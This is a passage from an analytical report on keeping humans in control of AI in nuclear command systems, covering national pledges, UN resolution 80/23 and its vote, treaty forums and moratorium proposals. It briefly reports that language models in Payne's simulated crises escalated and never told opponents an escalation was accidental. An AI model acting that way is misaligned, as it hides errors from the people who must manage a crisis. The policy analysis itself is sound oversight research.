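In a statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, India used nearly the same words as Biden and Xi. Manish Tewari, the member of parliament who delivered it, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He said India espouses the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports.

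"Espouse the principle" is weaker than "we will maintain" because it expresses an opinion about what all states should do and does not describe India's own systems. Still, India itself chose to raise the subject, and it was not repeating a text it had negotiated with others.

India also said in the same speech that it was prepared to turn two older promises into multilateral legal arrangements. These were its promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to use them against states that have none. As The Tribune reports it, the offer did not extend to the sentence about humans, so it was not an offer of a treaty on AI. A no-first-use treaty would not set rules for warning software, but it would give its members a reason to be careful about it, because a state that launched its missiles on a false warning would break its promise without meaning to.

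The part of the speech most relevant to alert levels is also not about AI. It concerns a resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which India has put forward in the General Assembly since 1998 and which calls on states to take nuclear weapons off alert and stop aiming them at targets. A missile that is off alert needs hours or days of preparation, whether a person or a machine gives the order. The speech also supports India's other traditional resolution, which calls for a convention prohibiting the "use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons. So India's diplomats include threats when they want to, and they left them out of the sentence about human decisions.

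### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and Trump also met each of the other two separately. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February.

The three leaders issued a joint declaration that does not mention AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), from the China newsletter Sinocism, found that the American text differed from the Chinese one only in how it translated Xi's title.

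In the fourth point, the three countries reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say they will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

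The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five nuclear-weapon states issued it jointly on 3 January 2022. Less than eight weeks later, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, Putin publicly ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special regime of combat duty. Nothing in the sentence forbade this escalation signalling, which shows how much such wording can leave out.

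The promised dialogue could still take up AI. China has long refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. It has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, according to estimates in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). That objection is much weaker against a rule about human control, which would apply equally to each state whatever the size of its arsenal.

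The official Chinese account of the separate Trump-Xi meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does mention AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, whereas it describes a plan of action for the relationship as something that "the two sides agreed". It does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons, and it records no reply from Trump about AI.

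### What Bessent said

The claim of a military agreement comes from an interview that Bessent gave to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* carries his words. He used "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and he described the agreement in three different ways:

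- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers every military decision in which software plays a part, even moving a single truck. The other two cover only decisions about major military actions, and the third covers only decisions to launch them. Bessent does not mention nuclear weapons in any version, although using them would count as a major military action. None of the three requires human control, because an officer who watches a program work and could in theory object is arguably "involved".

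Bessent also spoke of what "it says", as if referring to a document. But no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The nearest Chinese wording is Xi's general sentence about human control.

Trump's remarks were vaguer than his Treasury Secretary's. The Korea Times reports that he said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. At a press conference on 20 November, he spoke of future cooperation, saying that the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

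Bessent was in a position to know, since he had led the preparatory talks with China. An oral understanding between leaders can matter in a crisis, but it is hard for anyone else to rely on. Officials in either country who did not attend the meeting have no text to turn into orders, and a later president could deny any agreement. For now, the Biden-Xi sentence of 2024 is better evidence of what Washington and Beijing have agreed. It is shorter and comes from an earlier administration, but it names nuclear weapons and both governments published it.

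Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

### The promises applied to the invented crisis

One such scenario is the invented crisis between States A and B, in which a test rocket set off eight minutes of automated alerts. The answers below take each promise in turn and assume that both states had made it. They are only a reading of the words, because no government has published an interpretation of its own text.

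| Would the promise require a person? | Classifying the rocket as an attack | Moving launchers, bombers and submarines | Sending the nuclear warning | Launch-on-warning readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 formula and 2023 draft | Probably, if "critical" | Doubtful | Doubtful | Arguably, as a step towards "executing" |
| United States and China, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| India, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
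| Bessent, "any military decisions" | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bessent, "major" actions | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The two texts about the "decision to use" would permit the whole exchange, since nobody in it decides to use anything.

The 2022 wording does better because it covers the first mistake, when the system treated the rocket as an attack. If an officer in State A had been required to confirm the attack first, the launchers might never have left their garrisons. But A could technically keep the promise by sending the same sensor data along two paths. An officer would check everything that reached the president's screen, since it informs decisions about nuclear use. The dispersal program would receive the data unchecked, and A would say that the program only protects its forces. B would still see the launchers move and might conclude that A was preparing to attack.

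Bessent's first version has the opposite gap. It covers orders to move forces but probably not the label that triggers them, since classifying a rocket is not obviously a military decision. It also applies only if the software is "SI", so if A's dispersal program were a simple rule, such as "if two sensors agree, move the launchers", A could say no AI had taken part. Combining Bessent's list of actions with the neutral language of 2022 would cover most of the exchange, but no state has promised anything that broad.

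Some agreements that predate the debate about AI might have helped A and B more. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, and in 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. If B had announced its test in advance and A had entered it into the warning system, the first move would probably not have happened. Notification only works for planned launches, and the India-Pakistan agreement does not cover cruise missiles, the type that Pakistan had to assess in May 2025.

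### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

Trump and Xi had agreed on one practical measure before Shenzhen, when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese statement, which was one page long and gave few details, also described a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents.

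Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a 10 November speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. A cyberattack by a runaway commercial model would count as a serious incident. A faulty program in a nuclear command centre might also count, but neither government has said so.

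Neither leader presented the channel as a restraint on his own programme. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. After it, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". However, Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said at the White House that both countries should keep AI under human control.

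The channel is a confidence-building measure. A caller can tell the other side that a movement was a mistake but cannot prove it, and must first know that a mistake has occurred. In Payne's simulated crises, the language models never sent their opponents a message saying that an escalation had been accidental, so an official would have to notice the error, find its cause and get permission to admit it. That would be very hard in an eight-minute exchange, so the channel would be more useful alongside a rule that slowed the software down.

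Another result of the September summit looks more useful for the crisis between A and B. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. An officer who sees launchers moving would want to ask about them, whether or not AI was involved.

### Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The four remaining states have declared policies that bear on the question, though the texts described here do not deal with AI.

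Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The circumstances in which he may use them include receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies. The doctrine does not specify who or what judges whether the data are reliable. General Karakaev remarked that replacing the human was "currently impractical," but this was not a promise to keep a human in the role.

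Pakistan assigns nuclear decisions to its National Command Authority, a committee led by the prime minister. In 2013 Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. That position concerns conventional weapons that choose their own targets, and it does not necessarily extend to software that warns of a nuclear attack.

Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Its standard position is that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. A public promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would imply that it has such weapons, so Israel could probably accept only a rule that applied to all states and required no declaration about arsenals.

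North Korea's published policy comes closest to endorsing automation. A law of September 2022 gives the country's leader sole command of its nuclear forces and requires a nuclear strike to follow "automatically and immediately", under a preset plan, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention computers, so this may mean only that officers have standing orders to fire. Like Perimeter, the provision is meant to deter an attack on the leadership by making retaliation certain.

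The law also exposes a weakness in the phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A leader who approves such a plan has made a decision, perhaps years before the launch. If a machine later carried out the plan with nobody present, North Korea could argue that a human had decided, and the wording Biden and Xi agreed on would give little basis for disputing that. The 2022 formula would give a stronger basis because it requires human involvement in both making the decision and carrying it out.

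## Where the rules have been discussed

States without nuclear weapons can promise little themselves on this subject, although a nuclear war would harm them too. They have pressed for firmer rules in a series of international meetings, most of which the nuclear-armed states can ignore or block. The most detailed text from these meetings is General Assembly resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states is known to have voted for.

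### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico led the drafting of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and opened consultations in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta co-sponsored the draft, and ten more states joined later. The final text has nine preambular paragraphs giving the Assembly's reasons and four operative paragraphs stating what it wants.

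The Assembly opens the preamble by affirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would guarantee that nobody uses them, and that reducing risk is no substitute for elimination. Many governments without nuclear weapons want this wording in any text about safer command systems, because they worry that rules for handling the weapons will make the weapons look acceptable. In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly notes how quickly armed forces are adopting AI and refers to an earlier resolution on the subject, 79/239.

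In the fifth and sixth paragraphs, the Assembly describes how AI could reduce human control, distort the information leaders act on and shorten the time they have to respond, especially near a decision to launch. AI systems can also malfunction, be hacked, absorb biases from their training data or "hallucinate", producing false output that looks sound. The Assembly warns that such faults could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised nuclear use.

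In the next two paragraphs, the Assembly notes existing promises. It credits China and the United States with their 2024 statement about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but credits the broader 2022 promise only to France and Britain, although the United States also made it. This may be because American officials had not recently repeated it (General Cotton's assurance of March 2025 used the narrower version). The Assembly's quotation of the 2022 promise also omits "concerning nuclear weapons employment" after "sovereign decisions", which makes the promise look broader than it was.

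The ninth paragraph covers possible benefits, chiefly the use of AI to help verify disarmament. The operative part follows:

1. The Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies under which these systems stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also invites them to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they do this, without prejudice to national security.
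3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves this work to existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend, and the first operative paragraph has no addressee or deadline. Its scope is wide, however, because the word "including" means it covers old rule-based software as well as neural networks. It comes closest to the third meaning of human control, oversight of the whole command system, and does not specify which actions need a person's approval.

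The second operative paragraph is more specific but applies to fewer states. In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India could say that the paragraph does not concern them, although India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state. The preamble records promises from all of the five except Russia, which had made none. But the Assembly asks for policies that put human control into practice, and a one-sentence promise hardly does that, so the other four also have more to do.

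The resolution creates no new process, and the Assembly did not ask for a report, an expert group or money. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Mexico presented this as an advantage when it introduced the draft. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, explain that a UN cash shortage had made delegations careful about the cost of anything they proposed that autumn. As a result, the subject had no dedicated staff or meetings, and no document was due before the next session.

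In the invented crisis between States A and B, the resolution would apply to all four automated moves, since the software that makes them is presumably part of each side's command system. But it probably would not have stopped any of them. State A could say that an officer supervised its dispersal program and could switch it off, and that no software initiated a decision on *use*. The resolution does not mention alert levels, troop movements or threats made by software.

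### The vote

Each autumn the General Assembly's First Committee, in which all 193 UN members sit, votes on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does. According to the official United Nations voting record, the committee voted on this one at its 22nd meeting, on 31 October 2025. Some sources give 6 November, perhaps because the committee voted on several other drafts that day.

The committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six are nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan had abstained in committee and presumably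 did so again, since the number of abstentions stayed the same.

The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. The table compares those votes with the vote on a broader resolution about military AI, which the committee approved that autumn.

| State | Nuclear AI resolution as a whole | Paragraph on AI's technical flaws | Paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | Broader resolution on military AI |
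|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No | No |
| North Korea | No | Abstained | Abstained | No |
| France | No | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Yes | Abstained | Yes |

So five of the nine were willing to discuss military AI at the UN but would not support this text on nuclear weapons. They may have objected to its wording, to outsiders discussing their command systems, or both.

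The three Western nuclear powers opposed the resolution, while the other 29 NATO members abstained, as did Japan and South Korea. Australia, also an American ally, voted in favour. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution but voted for the paragraph that brings the subject back in 2026, which suggests that they objected more to the text than to the topic.

In *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the committee, lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States as the states that asked for votes on the draft. The committee did not vote separately on the first operative paragraph, the demand for human control, so the results cannot show whether any government rejects the demand itself.

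### The objections and the sponsors' replies

UN rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico could not rebut its critics one by one. Its replies come from its speech introducing the draft and from the draft's text.

Russia called the draft premature. Its delegate said that states share no definition of AI or of human control, and that until they do, any declaration would be speculative and open to conflicting readings. India, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), likewise said that the subject needed more deliberation because states understand its concepts differently. Mexico answered that the Assembly had to begin somewhere and that waiting would increase the risk. The draft's third operative paragraph asks states to work out the common understandings that Russia found missing.

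Russia is right that "human control" has no agreed definition, since governments use the term in at least three senses. The lack of an agreed definition of AI matters less here, because the Assembly's demand covers command systems whether or not they use AI. Negotiators often settle definitions during talks, so a lack of agreed terms is a weak reason not to start them.

Russia also objected to the forum. It wanted the nuclear aspects of AI discussed together with other questions of strategic stability (the conditions under which no side has a reason to strike first), and mainly among states that have nuclear weapons, because the matter is so sensitive. Australia agreed that those states must be part of future discussions, but it supported the resolution and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to them. Mexico's draft set up no rival process, and Mexico noted that the Non-Aligned Movement, a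 large group of mostly developing countries, had raised the same concern. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* reports that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. Among them was Mozambique, which warned that most existing safeguards predate "the age of algorithmic warfare".

Russia's preference for a smaller group is practical, because only the owners of a command system can change it. But a smaller group would leave the timing entirely to governments that have shown little urgency.

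Several states thought the draft dwelt too much on risk. Japan gave this as its reason for abstaining. India said that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Australia and Switzerland made similar points but still voted in favour. The sponsors' reply is the ninth preambular paragraph, which concerns AI as a tool for disarmament. Australia welcomed it but wanted more. The paragraph does not really answer India, which was talking about better command systems for weapons it intends to keep.

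India also told the committee that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. It said this almost a year before its better-known statement of the same principle in October 2026.

Switzerland made the most technical criticism. It abstained on the sixth preambular paragraph because it thought the wording confused malfunction and intrusion, which affect all digital systems, with weaknesses particular to AI. It also thought the paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Mexico's speech did not address these points. The Swiss are probably right that the paragraph confuses two kinds of fault, but this isn't a serious flaw in a rule about keeping people in charge, since an officer has to catch the error whatever its source.

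Other supporters thought the text was too weak. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Egypt and Zimbabwe said that the risks were real, not merely "possible" as described in the title. Zimbabwe added that its vote did not give anyone permission to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Mexico's speech contained an answer to this last worry, a request that members read the measures in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament.

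Switzerland credited Mexico with making the text more focused and balanced during the consultations, and said this had contributed to its vote in favour. The changes did not win over any nuclear-armed state.

France gave a joint explanation of the three Western votes on 31 October. Three days later the United States commented separately on the year's nuclear resolutions as a whole. It blamed the lack of progress on disarmament on China and Russia, which it said refused serious arms control, rather than on a shortage of conferences, working groups or joint statements. It also asked sponsors to reintroduce their annual texts only every two or three years. That request is consistent with the American vote against returning to the subject in 2026, cast despite Mexico's assurance that its draft would cost nothing.

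Under the paragraph on the 2026 agenda, any state could propose a follow-up, but none had to. No second resolution on nuclear command had come to light by early December 2026. The committee took up other nuclear texts that autumn. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that on 27 October the committee approved Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions.

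### The broader resolutions on military AI

Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers military AI in general. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the draft warned of miscalculation and escalation, encouraged states to share knowledge voluntarily, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it in committee.

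The Netherlands and South Korea proposed a successor in 2025, and the Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it. In the explanation that Bjertén and Varella quote, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralised control" over a critical technology and American forces. It also argued that UN efforts to decide how AI develops would infringe national sovereignty and hold back innovation.

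These objections concern the broader resolution and are not the American case against resolution 80/23. A government can reject UN oversight of its military AI and still believe that a president should decide on nuclear use. The difference may matter in later negotiations, because nuclear-armed states would not need a UN regime to agree on human control.

The successor resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states. Governments were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for new norms and possible next steps. Governments don't adopt rules at informal exchanges, but officials can compare proposals without committing their governments. Time for nuclear command is limited because it is only one of many subjects under discussion.

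### Two treaty conferences in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members normally review the treaty every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus, so any member can block it.

The review conference that ended in May 2026 failed to reach consensus, like those of 2015 and 2022. Any wording on AI in its drafts therefore has no standing as an agreed text, although diplomats may reuse it. If the members had agreed, the result would still have been a political commitment, but it would have included Russia, which has made no such promise so far.

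The 2022 conference also failed, but Britain, France and the United States used it to publish their formula on human control in a working paper, which needed no one else's approval. On nuclear AI, the conference was more useful for publishing promises than for negotiating them.

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, reject nuclear weapons altogether, and they can decide by a two-thirds vote when they fail to reach consensus. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a report in Telugu from an Indian news outlet, 75 states at the conference called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control, and warned of the dangers of building AI and other new technologies into nuclear command.

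Agreement was easier because none of the parties had a nuclear command system to defend. They could amend their treaty to include a rule on AI, but it would bind only states that have already given up nuclear weapons. Their call adds to the political pressure, as resolution 80/23 does, but it has the same weakness as the resolution.

### The five nuclear-weapon states and the Conference on Disarmament

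China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have held their own consultations, usually called the P5 process, since 2009. They meet in private, take turns chairing and issue a joint text only if all five agree. Their best-known text is the joint statement on nuclear war of January 2022.

The five nuclear-weapon states have published no equivalent joint statement on AI. The preamble of resolution 80/23 shows that at the end of 2025 four of them were on record supporting human control, in two different versions, and Russia was in neither. A joint sentence on human control seems achievable, since Russia's General Karakaev has said that replacing the human is impractical for now. The five would have to choose between the narrow and broad versions, and would probably settle on the narrow one.

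This group is close to what Russia asked for in the First Committee. It could discuss warning software in more detail than a meeting of 193 states could, and an agreement among the five would cover the great majority of the world's warheads. But the group does not include India and Pakistan, where warning times are shortest, or North Korea, whose law already provides for "automatic" retaliation.

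All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that the General Assembly regards as the only standing forum for negotiating disarmament treaties. It works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since its talks on a nuclear test ban in the 1990s. Mexico complained in the 2025 debate that the conference still could not begin negotiations. Pakistan, for example, has long opposed talks there on a treaty that would end the production of material for bombs without dealing with existing stocks. Talks on a nuclear AI treaty would also require consensus, so any member could block them.

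The UN Security Council could in theory impose a binding rule on every state, but any of its five permanent members could veto it.

In December 2025 the Assembly voted 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. The group is to meet for the first time in 2027, and it may be relevant to checking a rule on AI if states ever agree on one, although it would need a wider mandate to look at software. The United States objected to the cost. Russia argued that nobody can design verification before knowing what a treaty will require, and said it would treat the group's work as having no authority in later negotiations. Russia's argument would apply to AI as well, but negotiators could also learn from research on methods which promises they could check.

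### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also founded the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments attend by invitation, along with companies and researchers. Each summit ends with a non-binding text that governments may choose to endorse, so no state can block it.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, produced the general call to action that China and the United States both joined. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, went further on nuclear weapons. Its "Blueprint for Action", which about sixty governments endorsed, repeated almost word for word the 2022 formula on human control that Washington had dropped from its own declaration a year earlier. Most of these governments had no nuclear weapons, which suggests that a government may back such a clause even when it has nothing to promise. China attended but did not endorse the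 blueprint. Two months later Xi agreed with Biden on the narrower sentence, and the difference between the two texts may indicate what China was prepared to accept.

Support had shrunk by the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only about 35 of the roughly 85 governments present endorsed its closing text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The summits work well for spreading wording among willing states, but they cannot hold a government to its endorsement when the administration changes. Russia has been outside the process from the start.

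### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have talked for much longer about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The main talks are held in Geneva by a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. All nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea are parties to the treaty. The group decides by consensus.

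Other states, frustrated with the pace, also took the subject to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first such vote, in 2023, when the committee approved a text by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and Russia objected that it undermined the expert group. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted that year's text by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The opponents now included the United States but no longer India. The resolution called on the parties to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement, with a view to future negotiations.

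The expert group has produced nothing on nuclear command, which is outside the scope of a convention on conventional weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to a program that classifies radar tracks or advises a president. But the talks' vocabulary for overseeing a whole system is more precise than anything in the nuclear promises.

The expert group's work could also affect nuclear risk indirectly. Erskine and Miller's example, in which autonomous aircraft or submarines from rival navies react to one another, begins with conventional weapons, which the group covers. A rule requiring a person to approve attacks by these craft could stop a clash at sea before it involved nuclear forces. The rule would not cover launchers dispatched from their garrisons by a program, because moving a launcher is not an attack.

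## Proposals for a moratorium

A state can declare a moratorium without anyone else's agreement, which a text in a consensus-based forum would require. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024) recommends moratoria for times when new treaties cannot be agreed.

A president or foreign ministry usually declares a moratorium, but a legislature can too. In 1992 the US Congress stopped American nuclear tests for nine months and barred them from late 1996 unless another state tested. That law used two common ways of ending a pause, a fixed date and a trigger that depends on what other states do. A third is a condition, such as solving a technical problem.

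A moratorium can begin without agreed definitions or inspectors, so states that refuse a treaty may still accept one, and declaring one puts pressure on rivals to match it. Writing about autonomous weapons, Cleobury warns that differently worded national moratoria would cause arguments about interpretation. He also claims that most states treat a declared moratorium as having the same effect as a legal obligation, but their record of observing moratoria is weaker than that suggests.

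### Three earlier moratoria

| | Nuclear explosive tests | Destructive anti-satellite missile tests | Intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Nuclear explosions | Destroying a satellite with a missile launched from Earth | Deploying land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| What could continue | Simulations, experiments without a nuclear chain reaction that sustains itself, warhead production | Developing and keeping the missiles | Developing the missiles; deploying similar ones on ships and aircraft |
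| How others could see a breach | Seismic waves and radioactive traces | Debris on radar | Satellite images and intelligence, often disputed |
| How long it held | 1958–61; then from 1996 among the five nuclear-weapon states, more than 28 years by November 2024 | From April 2022 for the United States, about two and a half years by November 2024 | From 2019 to August 2025, by Russia's account |

The first pause in nuclear testing ended abruptly in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed after nearly three years. The second began piecemeal in the early 1990s and became a shared pause only in 1996. France and China both set off nuclear explosions during negotiations on the test-ban treaty, although Cleobury describes the pause as a signal from the five nuclear-weapon states that preceded those negotiations.

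It has lasted since then partly because breaches are hard to hide, although American officials have accused Russia and China of very small explosions that instruments might miss. Cleobury adds that breaking the pause now has more serious consequences than it once did, because governments have come to see not testing as an international norm. India, which tested in 1998, restated its own voluntary moratorium in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). But even an old moratorium can be reconsidered. In October 2025, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

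The United States declared the anti-satellite pause five months after Russia blew up one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces in orbit. The UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. Of the three other states that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. According to Cleobury, no country opposes the idea in principle, but some do not want to support an American initiative. A pause on nuclear AI that Washington announced alone might meet the same response.

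The missile moratorium fared worst. After the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, Russia promised not to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did so first. NATO governments dismissed the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed such a missile in breach of the treaty. In November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by its promise. Cleobury suggests the Dnipro strike might not have happened if the United States had agreed to a mutual moratorium. This seems doubtful, since Russia had evidently developed the missile while its promise was in place.

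A closer parallel for AI may be a fourth moratorium that Cleobury discusses, on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Britain, France, Russia and the United States all say they have stopped production, but he concedes that it is hard to know whether they have. Software in a command bunker would be at least as hard to detect. The four countries' example has also not persuaded China or Pakistan to begin treaty talks.

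### Whether the 2024 affirmation was a moratorium

Cleobury argues that a moratorium on nuclear AI already exists in part. He calls the statement Biden and Xi agreed on in November 2024 "a form of moratorium" and says the same of the 2022 statement by Britain, France and the United States. He would like all five nuclear-weapon states to make such a statement jointly and the Security Council to endorse it.

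Cleobury defines a moratorium as a suspension, though, which means something has to stop. Neither the United States nor China is known to have had a system it needed to switch off after the Lima meeting, and the text of the affirmation refers to "maintaining" human control. But Cleobury also counts China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a moratorium, so he evidently includes promises not to start something. The affirmation is a moratorium in that looser sense, because it is a promise not to give AI the decision to use nuclear weapons.

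The affirmation did not pause the adoption of AI in the rest of the command system. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. An interview in the defence magazine War on the Rocks calls the affirmation "modest progress" and mentions continuing American work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. None of this breaks the commitment. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls the affirmation an encouraging precedent but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. A government that wanted a pause would therefore have to specify which software it was excluding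 from the command system.

### Saltini's pause on high-risk models

The most developed proposal for a moratorium is by Alice Saltini, then at the European Leadership Network, a pan-European security think tank. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states stop integrating high-risk AI models into their command systems. The US State Department funded the project, which brought together experts from all five countries for two workshops and two tabletop exercises. In the exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis, though younger participants tended to trust the AI more. If leaders behaved like the sceptical participants, a pause would hamper them little in a crisis, but an exercise among experts is weak evidence of how leaders would behave.

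Saltini's framework rates an AI system on two sets of risks. The first concerns the technology:

- **Transparency:** how well people can understand why the model reached a conclusion.
- **Generalisability, performance and scalability:** how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it does them, and how much it improves with more data and computing power.
- **Reliability:** how prone it is to confident errors and cyberattacks, and how far people can steer its behaviour.

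Saltini counts good performance as a risk, reasoning that models bring new dangers as they grow more capable, especially if nobody understands them. But a better model may also make fewer errors, which should improve its reliability rating, and the framework does not specify how much one effect should offset the other.

The second set of risks depends on where the model is used and how independently it works. Saltini distinguishes light automation of a single task, semi-autonomous systems that leave crucial decisions to people, and full autonomy. She also gives examples of four levels of impact. The last column of the table matches them with the invented crisis between States A and B.

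| Impact | Saltini's examples | Nearest step in the invented crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, routing messages, training | None |
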